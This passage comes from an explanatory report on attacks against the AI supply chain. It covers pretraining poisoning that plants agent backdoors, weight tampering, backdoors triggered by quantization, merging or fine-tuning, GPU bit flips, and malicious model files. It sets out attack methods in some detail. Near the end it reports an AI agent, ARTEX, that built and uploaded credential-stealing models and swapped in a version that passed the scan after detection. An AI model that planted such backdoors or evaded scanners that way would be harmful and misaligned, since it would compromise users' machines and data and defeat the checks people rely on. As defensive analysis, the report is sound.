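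They also simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training cut it almost to zero on Pythia. The test favoured the defender because the clean examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't deliberately design such training.

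Ordinary safety training may sometimes remove a backdoor by chance. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and in the experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues it removed the backdoor meant to make the model comply with such requests. They contrast this with the "sleeper agent" models of Hubinger and colleagues, which kept their backdoors through safety training. Those backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which gives an attacker much more influence than scattering documents through a web crawl.

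The type of post-training matters too, but the results are mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data planted a backdoor with an attack success rate above 90%, and clean DPO then deactivated it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) started with software-engineering agents that already had backdoors. Clean supervised fine-tuning greatly weakened these, but reinforcement learning afterwards could preserve what remained, and in some settings it raised the attack success rate again. So developers can't assume that every additional stage of clean training will weaken a backdoor.

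### Planting a command in an agent

Souly and colleagues left open whether pretraining poison could make an agent take a harmful action after realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

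The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server. This is much more serious than making it output gibberish, because the attacker can change the script at any time and so control what happens on the victim's machine.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison:

- Demonstrations were imitation conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command.
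- Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a changelog or an operations manual, as if it were a fact about how some system works.

They also compared two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company. An agent working on that company's machines would encounter such paths anyway, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything after the model's release.

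Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. For the largest model after all post-training, their reported success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.7%, against 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that because post-training is full of conversations, it overwrites a pattern of conversation but leaves a false belief uncorrected. If they are right, a developer who searches the training data for suspicious dialogues would be looking for the weaker form of the attack.

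The later stages did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor also worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a buyer who only compared benchmark scores would not notice the backdoor.

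### What a 92.7% success rate means

These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command in any of 32 tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^32

With p = 8%, this gives about 93%. An agent that usually behaves well could therefore have a reported rate of 92.7%, so readers also need the single-try rates in the paper's appendix. The table shows both measures for declarations at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs.

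| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest model ran the attacker's command about half the time when it was given the ordinary trigger, but the rare trigger worked less than once in fifty tries.

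Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but their test repeats the same request 32 times, whereas real users make different requests. If every prompt had the average 1.8% chance of success with the rare trigger, 32 tries would have succeeded at least once on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have come mostly from a small group of vulnerable prompts. An attacker who could place the trigger in 32 different requests would have roughly a 44% chance of at least one success, so the 10.5% figure understates that risk.

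The results also varied widely between training runs. For the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Three runs that differ this much are too few to estimate the average reliably, but they show that the backdoor can survive.

### Can 250 documents compromise any model?

Many people know the work of Souly and colleagues through a simpler claim. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that just 250 bad documents can secretly produce a backdoor in large language models. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the paper, said in a blog post that this holds "regardless of model size or training data volume". Both statements fairly describe the gibberish experiment, but they are misleading if a reader takes "backdoor" to mean any behaviour an attacker might want, or thinks the result covers finished assistants.

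Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison. The results below are for declarations after all post-training, with one training run per combination.

| Poisoned documents | Model size and trigger | Training tokens | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion, rare | 15 billion | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion, rare | 40 billion | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion, rare | 100 billion | 0.8% | 0.04% |
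| 2,500 | 0.6 billion, rare | 15 billion | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion, rare | 100 billion | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion, ordinary | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion, ordinary | 40 billion | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 250 | 0.6 and 1.7 billion, both triggers; 4 billion, ordinary | 15 to 100 billion | 0.0% | 0.00% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, it worked on 14 of 1,000 prompts, which is the 1.4% that Hu and colleagues mention in their conclusion, but in only about 22 of 32,000 tries. The effect is probably real, because the same model never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger. But an attacker would need to get the trigger into about 1,000 requests for an even chance of at least one success. Chance evidently had a large influence on these figures, since the attack did slightly worse with 50,000 documents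 than with 2,500 in the same model.

Document counts are also hard to compare because the documents differ in length. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens in the gibberish experiment and about 200 in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, so 250 documents in the first contain roughly as much text as 2,500 in the second (420,000 tokens against 500,000). Even with similar amounts of poisoned text, the first experiment reliably produced gibberish, while the second made an agent run the command in only 0.07% of tries.

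The 92.7% result required far more poisoned documents, about 500,000 at a poison rate of 0.1%. If only 0.13% of attempted web pages end up in the final data, an attacker who relied on comments would have to try to comment on about 385 million pages (500,000 / 0.0013). An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would still need about 12.6 million comments to stay up. That is more than 300 times the number of English-language Pravda articles that researchers found in Common Crawl.

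An attacker may need fewer than 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tested the most dangerous combination, the largest model with the ordinary trigger, only with 250 documents and with all 500,000, so the attack could start to work anywhere in that range. The large gap between declarations and demonstrations also suggests that someone may find more efficient wording.

A little poison may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, even after post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that their gibberish attack survived at a poison rate as low as 0.001%, which is a million tokens, a little more than twice the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. Their documents imitated conversations, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but a small campaign seems more likely to succeed at making finished chatbots produce nonsense than at taking over agents.

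Nobody has shown that these numbers hold at the scale of current commercial models. The largest model in the gibberish experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Mellum 2, which is a similar size, was trained on about 40 times as many. That is nearly 900 tokens per weight for Mellum 2, compared with 20 in the main experiment and 40 in the variants with the most text. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant over a more than twentyfold range of training data. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to add poison in proportion to the size of the training set, but the experiment didn't measure what 250 documents would do to Mellum 2.

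### Do larger models keep poison better or lose it?

Hu and colleagues found that, at a poison rate of 0.1%, attacks with either trigger succeeded more often on larger models. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned comments could bias a model towards a brand, and found that larger models were less vulnerable.

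Researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text containing comments that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault. They checked which brand the model assigned a higher probability in comparisons it hadn't seen. At a poison rate of 0.1%, preference for the favoured brand rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After clean supervised fine-tuning, 7.4 points (about 40% of the original effect) remained in the smallest model and 2.6 points (about 14%) in the largest. When the comments had no labels such as "Q" and "A", and so looked most like ordinary comments, the effect in the largest model disappeared.

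Some of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Graf and colleagues measured how much of a preference a model kept by comparing the same preference before and after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues couldn't make this comparison properly, because a model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests. From the end of supervised fine-tuning onwards, their models of all three sizes kept most of the backdoor with the ordinary trigger. The larger models may therefore have learned the backdoor better without being any better at keeping it.

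The 32-try measure can't explain the difference, because the single-try rates also rose with model size. The payload is probably a bigger factor. A brand preference affects ordinary answers, which clean fine-tuning adjusts. A command tied to a particular trigger rarely comes up in clean training, so nothing corrects it directly. If so, a larger model could be better both at learning a rare rule and at adapting its general opinions to new training.

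Neither trend is reliable enough to extrapolate to much larger models. The model sizes in the two experiments overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights. In that range, the preference that remained in Graf and colleagues' models was actually slightly higher at 1.3 billion weights than at 709 million, though the differences are small and rest on 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands. The trend in the other experiment did not hold with less poison. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-weight model was far more vulnerable than the 4-billion-weight one, although these were single runs with different amounts of clean text.

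The older results don't settle the matter either. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted product preferences survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models with up to 7 billion weights, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline. In their tests, larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that reveals confidential instructions, but size had no clear effect on the other attacks. Planting a brand preference and a triggered command in the same set of models, with the same post-training, would show whether the payload explains the disagreement.

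## How can someone who holds a model's weights change what it does?

Unlike an outsider, someone who trains, hosts or handles a model can choose both the training data and the training settings, and doesn't have to get poisoned text past anyone's filters. For example, they can download Mellum 2, train it to add a hidden behaviour, check that the behaviour works, starting again if it doesn't, and then upload the result as an improved version.

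RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists several ways to get access to a model's weights: a compromised supplier, an insider, stolen credentials, or tampering with the steps that build and package the model. RAND rates the attack as only moderately difficult, because public model repositories have grown and buyers often can't verify a model's history.

### Training for two goals at once

The attacker wants to plant a backdoor and keep the model's ordinary answers normal. Both goals fit into one quantity that training lowers:

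L(θ) = λ · average[−log p(bad answer | input with trigger)] + (1 − λ) · average[−log p(normal answer | ordinary input)]

Here θ is the model's weights, and −log p is the same loss that pretraining lowers. The number λ, between 0 and 1, balances the backdoor's reliability against good ordinary behaviour. In practice, λ is the share of training examples that carry the attack.

In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) used an objective of this form to attack LIQUID-7B, which produces both text and pictures. They first trained it to draw a chosen subject whenever the prompt contained a harmless word such as "cool", by making it copy the logits that a clean model produced when asked openly for that subject. They then used the two-part objective to train it to follow such a picture with matching text. The trigger word led to pictures and text that jointly promoted a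 brand or an ideology in 55% of generations.

A small calculation shows why an ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor. Suppose the payroll firm tries a tampered copy of Mellum 2 on 1,000 programming tasks. The clean model solves 80% of such tasks. The tampered copy does too, except that it always fails when the trigger is present, which happens in one ordinary task in a million. Its expected score is

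(1 − 0.000001) × 80% + 0.000001 × 0% = 79.99992%

The chance that at least one of the 1,000 tasks contains the trigger is about 0.1%. If one did, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Random variation typically moves a score on a test of this size by about 1.3 points.

Real attacks don't always keep ordinary behaviour so intact. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to misbehave when one particular person spoke. Their main target was the actress Judi Dench, and they needed only two minutes of real recordings, plus 18 minutes of cloned speech. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's Whisper-medium output the attacker's phrase for 90.2% of her unseen clips and 1.7% of other people's. But its word error rate on FLEURS, a speech benchmark, rose from 6.69% to 13.24%, so a comparison with the original Whisper would have shown that something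 was wrong.

A backdoor in one model can also control another, unaltered model. In a further test, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcripts. When they passed the transcripts to agents built on unmodified models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Fine-tuning Whisper on clean data removed the backdoor.

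A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary topic. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, designed triggers from words that a chosen group of users would naturally type, such as the names of live-streaming tools. When a trigger appears, the backdoored agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker in a web request that resembles a search. They generated 2,500 training examples for each trigger, far more than the 750 that an earlier experiment needed to plant a hidden tool call. The attack works only if the agent has a memory of the user and fairly free access to the web.

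### Editing a single fact

An attacker who wants to change one fact can skip training and alter one layer directly. Researchers developed such methods to correct models' mistakes. Some of the matrices in a language model work partly like a lookup table. A matrix W receives a list of numbers k that represents, say, the Eiffel Tower, and its output Wk carries facts about the tower to later layers. The attacker finds an output v* that leads to the false answer and changes the matrix to

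W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For a different input j, the output changes by the planted correction, (v* − Wk), multiplied by (kᵀj)/(kᵀk), which measures how much j overlaps with k. If the overlap is 2%, the output moves by 2% of the correction, and if it is zero, the output doesn't change. Practical methods use a more elaborate formula that changes the outputs for common inputs even less. The attacker needs the weights, but very little computation and almost no data.

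In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger with PoisonGPT, a version of the open model GPT-J-6B that it had edited to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under a name that resembled the real developer's.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor this way, by attaching an answer to a trigger phrase instead of a real subject. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares one such method, BadEdit, with other attacks.

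### Adapters and merged models

Many people download only an adapter and attach it to a model they already have. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores a change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 16 stores a change to it in only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many, so it takes few resources to train and little time to download.

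That also makes a malicious LoRA easy to produce. For *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) used four published attacks to make 840 backdoored LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. The triggers included common adjectives, secret keywords and characters that look like ordinary letters. Without a trigger in the prompt, the LoRAs still produced good images. According to Liu and Zhang, Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation models in June 2026 and found that more than 70% were based on LoRAs, so a malicious LoRA could reach many users.

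According to their analysis, the attacks work because training changes the matrix in roughly the same way as the formula for editing a fact. Each training example that contains the trigger adds a column of numbers multiplied by the row that represents the trigger, and over many examples these additions sum to roughly one column times that row. The changed matrix responds strongly to the trigger and weakly to unrelated words. The change also leaves a trace in the weights that a detector can look for.

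Users often merge adapters, or whole models, to combine their abilities. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning backdoors, cites research in which malicious adapters kept their backdoors after being merged with harmless ones.

Merging models can also switch on a hidden behaviour. Suppose two people fine-tune the same base model θ₀, one adding the change Δ₁ and the other Δ₂. A simple merge gives θ₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂, so with α = 0.5 each change has half its original strength. An attacker can train Δ₁ so that the model behaves well with Δ₁ at full strength and badly with it at partial strength. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *All-in-One* (2026). Their tampered model complied with 6% of harmful requests before merging, about the same as the original, and 98% after a simple merge with a harmless public model.

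### Behaviour that appears after compression

A large model often doesn't fit on the user's machine, so the user compresses it through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. The compressed weights differ slightly from the ones the user downloaded and perhaps tested. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed how to hide an attack in that difference.

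Suppose a method allows only the levels −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the largest weight in a block is 0.8. The method divides every weight in the block by 0.8, rounds to the nearest level, and multiplies by 0.8 again when the model runs. A weight of 0.42 becomes 0.525, rounds to 0.5, and comes back as 0.4. Every weight between 0.2 and 0.6 also comes back as 0.4, so an attacker can move the original anywhere in that range without affecting the compressed model. Real methods have more levels and narrower ranges, but there are billions of weights to adjust. The attack has three steps:

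1. Train the model to misbehave, both before and after compression.
2. Calculate the range in which each weight can move without changing the compressed model.
3. Train the full-precision model to behave well, and whenever a weight leaves its range, move it back to the edge.

The compressed model is then certain to be the malicious one from the first step. The third step can fail if the ranges are too narrow to allow good behaviour, but Egashira and colleagues usually found them wide enough. They attacked StarCoder-3b, a coding model, so that it would write insecure code after any of three common kinds of compression.

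| Version of StarCoder-3b | Completions without a security flaw | Coding benchmark (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 70.5% | 20.2% |
| Attacked, full precision | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| Attacked, compressed with LLM.int8() | 2.8% | 19.8% |
| Attacked, compressed with NF4 | 5.6% | 19.5% |
| Attacked, compressed with FP4 | 7.2% | 20.9% |

Before compression, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so the attacker could honestly advertise its test results. The security tests covered only the four kinds of Python flaw that the attack had trained for, so they don't imply that 97% of all its code would be insecure.

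Later researchers extended the attack to more formats. *Mind the Gap* (2025) adapted it to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, and tested nine of its compression types on three models. Zhan and colleagues then dropped the exact ranges and trained a single model to turn malicious after many different changes. Their objective is

L(θ) = L_good(θ) + Σ λ_T · L_bad(T(θ))

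where T(θ) is the model after a change T, such as compression, merging or pruning (deleting the less important weights), and λ_T sets how much each change counts. Because the attacker can't know which settings a user will choose, the training uses rough imitations of each change. Random noise stands in for rounding errors, for example.

Across four models, three kinds of bad behaviour and 13 changes, the attack success rate was at least 20% in 137 of 156 combinations. That is a low threshold, and the results varied widely. One Llama model complied with 6% of harmful requests before any change, 76% after NF4 compression and only 11% after one common GGUF compression. In two of the three scenarios, the tampered Llama model also kept only about 91% of the original's benchmark performance. A buyer would probably notice this drop if they tested both models, but could not make the comparison with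 only the tampered one.

A buyer who knows the trigger may still miss a backdoor by testing the model before it is compressed. In one scenario, a trigger phrase meant to make the model answer in Chinese had no effect on the uncompressed Llama model but worked in 95% of trials after NF4 compression. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model in the form in which it will run.

### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

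The payroll firm plans to fine-tune Mellum 2 on tasks it has bought, and an attacker can also use that fine-tuning as the trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave well on release and badly once a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's dataset.

At each step, the attack copied the model and fine-tuned the copy for 50 steps on a general set of instructions. It then measured how far the copy was from the desired bad behaviour, and adjusted the original model's weights in the direction that would have brought the copy closer to that behaviour. A separate term in the training objective kept the original close to a normal model. The training also rewarded bad behaviour after random changes to the weights, which made the attack work with a wider range of users' datasets and settings.

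One version inserted an advertising phrase into answers. Microsoft's Phi-2 did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the rate to 65.3%, on code to 47.2% and on medical questions to 43.8%, but fine-tuning on AlpacaGPT4, a set of general instructions, raised it to only 0.6%. The general instructions may have taught the model to give normal answers to the kind of question that would otherwise have produced the advertisement.

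Another version of the attack removed a model's safeguards when it was fine-tuned. The tampered Llama 3.2 3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 55.5% to 94.7% afterwards, depending on the dataset. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. After fine-tuning on code, the untampered model's compliance rose from 4.4% to 42.7%, while the tampered model's reached 89.9%. A firm that noticed the problem might therefore easily blame its own training.

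These were small models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, and the attack damaged some of their abilities. Llama 3.2 3B's score on HumanEval fell from 56.7% to 42.7% after the tampering.

### Backdoors in the structure or the compiler

A model also has a structure, the list of operations it performs on its inputs and weights. An attacker who writes or alters that list can add a branch that outputs zero for ordinary inputs and a large number for inputs that contain a certain pattern. If the branch contains no trainable weights, retraining leaves it in place. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) with image classifiers that kept their backdoors after retraining from scratch. The branch uses only ordinary mathematical operations, unlike the malicious programs that some model files carry.

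A malicious compiler can also add a backdoor, in the form of an extra branch, when it translates a model into a program that runs efficiently on a particular processor. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed how in *ImpNet* (2022). The attacker has to control the compiler or the service that runs it but never touches the model file, so a buyer who inspected the file or checked its digital signature would find nothing wrong.

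Researchers have demonstrated all these attacks on weights, structure and compilers, but there is no well-documented public case of a criminal or government harming someone with a backdoor planted in these ways. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If a backdoor activates once in a million requests, the user who gets the strange answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

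### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change the weights after the victim has loaded them, without altering the file. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row rapidly and repeatedly, it disturbs the neighbouring rows, and a weak cell there may lose or gain enough charge to flip its bit before the next refresh. This attack, called Rowhammer, doesn't require permission to write to the victim's memory.

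The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format stores a weight as one sign bit, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits m:

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The weight 0.5 has e = 14 and m = 0. Flipping the first bit of the exponent, 01110 in binary, gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. This is 65,536 times larger, and every calculation that uses the weight now produces an enormous number that can outweigh the rest. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

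In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They used NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found eight weak bits in the four sections of memory they tested. The attacker and the victim take turns using the same card. Just before the victim loads a model, the attacker frees a piece of memory that contains a weak bit, so that one of the model's weights is stored there. The attacker then hammers the neighbouring rows.

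One flip in the first exponent bit cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.02%. Random guessing among its 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. The 0.02% was the worst result from 50 attempts, each on a different weight. Across five models, eight attempts were enough on average to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Flips in the fraction bits lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

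Wrecking a model takes less precision than controlling it. *PrisonBreak* (2024) describes how to remove a language model's safeguards by flipping at most 25 chosen bits. *TFL* (2026) describes a more targeted attack that allows up to 50 flips. An attacker has to know the weights to choose these bits, and then needs weak memory cells in suitable places. The memory modules in the *TFL* experiment had about 5.5 million weak bits, whereas eight were found in the GPU experiment.

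### What later GPU attacks added, and what error correction stops

In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. GPUBreach gave an ordinary program access to all the GPU's memory and then, through bugs in NVIDIA's driver, full control of the computer. An attacker with this control can replace any weight or copy the whole model.

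The standard protection is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. These cards probably store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. ECC can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two, but with three it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without warning. It stops the GPUHammer attack on ResNet50 because that attack needs only one flip. ECC also uses about 6% of the card's memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests, so some operators leave it off.

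*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reads the rows next to the target much more often than earlier attacks did. With ECC off, it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many weak cells, two or three sometimes fall in the same group of bits protected by ECC.

With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, which Lin and colleagues estimate could cause about 5.5 hours of downtime a day for a cloud operator. They also took full control of the host computer, after four days of preparation and an attack that lasted less than two minutes. Using double flips, they had about 10 milliseconds before the card shut their program down. That was long enough only on computers with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a component that limits which parts of main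 memory a GPU can reach. A triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on, but they found only one they could use.

ECC still makes it very hard to change a chosen weight, because the attacker would need three weak cells in the right group. The more realistic dangers on a card with ECC are crashes and a takeover of the whole machine. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Operators can watch for sudden rises in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

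The attack worked on all four older workstation cards that Lin and colleagues targeted. It caused no bit flips on the newer cards they tried, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-centre processors use. The payroll firm would be most exposed if it rented time on a shared A6000 with ECC off. All known GPU attacks of this kind come from research laboratories.

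## How do model files and software tools carry malicious code?

Malware packaged with a model attacks the computer that loads it, whereas a backdoor in the weights changes what the model writes. The malware can run before the model produces any text. It has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file, so on the payroll firm's server it might reach the salary database, the cloud passwords and the fine-tuned weights.

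Malware is also easier to examine than weights, because an analyst can read its instructions or run them on an isolated machine. A poisoned chat template is readable, like malware, but it changes the model's answers, as tampered weights do, without altering the weights.

### Files that run code when they load

Python programmers have long saved models as pickle files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some of these instructions name a function, which the loader calls with values stored in the file. This lets Python save almost any kind of object, but it also lets an attacker name a function that starts a program when the victim loads the file.

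Rapid7, a security company, found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a pickle file, disguised as a version of the open-weight language model Qwen2, that gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. It stayed online for three days in March 2026, and people downloaded it 108 times. When the analyst found it, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet finished. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, which is too small to be Qwen2, since even a million weights would need about 2 megabytes at 16 bits each.

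The safetensors format removes the danger by storing only data. A safetensors file begins with a list of the model's tensors (arrays of numbers), giving the size and position of each, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory.

A restricted loader makes pickle files safer by allowing only the few functions needed to rebuild tensors. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build models, has used one by default since version 2.6. But neither safeguard affects the other files that come with a model, so a repository can hold a malicious Python program alongside safe weights. A safetensors file can also contain a backdoored model.

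### Custom code and the fake Qwen2 models

Model repositories can legitimately include Python programs. A loading library such as Hugging Face's Transformers can run common model designs without them, but someone who invents a new design can publish the code for it with the weights and give the code's location in the model's configuration file. Transformers is supposed to run this code only if the user sets trust_remote_code to true. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) call running untrusted code in this way a critical security concern.

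A campaign that began in September 2026 depended entirely on users accepting such code. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language article *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reported that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, because these are good for mining cryptocurrency. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a mining program, disguised it as part of the operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

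Hugging Face's scanners missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the attacker used newly written code in plain Python files. Pluto Security discovered the first wave only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope then removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

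The top repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but the known profits suggest a much smaller attack. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably from one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. A download infects a machine only if someone loads the model with custom code allowed, and one person or automated system can download a model many times.

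### When refusing custom code was not enough

On 4 June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), an attacker could put a malicious payload in a model's configuration file, and the standard loading command would run it even with the trust_remote_code option set to false. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026).

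In July, the security company Zafran reported similar flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and related models. Mascellino (2026) explained in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. An attacker could get past the check by making the two steps read different data. In one case, the library turned a missing setting into a file name and, if the repository contained a file with that name, ran it, even though the check had never looked for that file.

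Another flaw depended on timing. The library made two requests to the repository, one before the check and one before loading, and Zafran measured the gap between them at about 0.3 seconds. If the attacker changed the configuration during that gap, the library approved the harmless version and ran the malicious one. Suppose a repository gets 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly. One change at a random moment would then catch an average of

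10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 ≈ 0.035 downloads

so the attacker would need about 29 changes for each victim. This makes the flaw a poor way to attack one particular firm, but someone with a popular repository could keep trying.

Hugging Face had fixed the Diffusers flaws on 1 May, six weeks after Zafran reported the first two, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. The July announcement therefore mattered mainly to people with older copies. There were probably many, because Diffusers gets about seven million downloads a month and developers often build it into larger software packages that they are slow to update. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers and said Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it.

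### An AI agent that published malicious models

In November 2026, an attack combined several of these methods, and an AI agent appears to have carried out most of it. JFrog, which sells software-security tools and provides one of Hugging Face's scanners, described the attack on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The agent, ARTEX, is an attack tool that was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has high confidence that ARTEX built, uploaded and tested the models, but could not identify the person directing it.

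The first model posed as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and had three ways to run the same kind of program:

- Python files that ran if the user allowed custom code
- two malicious pickle files, which PyTorch's restricted loader blocks
- a chat template that tried to break out of the template software and run commands on the computer, which Transformers blocks but some model servers don't

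The program collected passwords and access keys from the server and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the machine that had created it. ARTEX had tested the attack on itself and published its own OpenAI key, database password and task list.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It had no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. The case is weak evidence about how much damage such attacks do, but it shows how quickly an agent can replace a detected attack with one that passes the scan.

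### How a chat template changes the answers

ARTEX's template tried to attack the computer. A template can also manipulate the model without escaping from anything, because its normal function is to assemble the text that the model reads.

Before every reply, the template marks where the user's message begins and where the model should answer. It can also include a system message, which contains instructions from whoever operates the model. Models learn in post-training to give these instructions priority. An attacker can rewrite the template to add their own system message, which never appears in the chat window.

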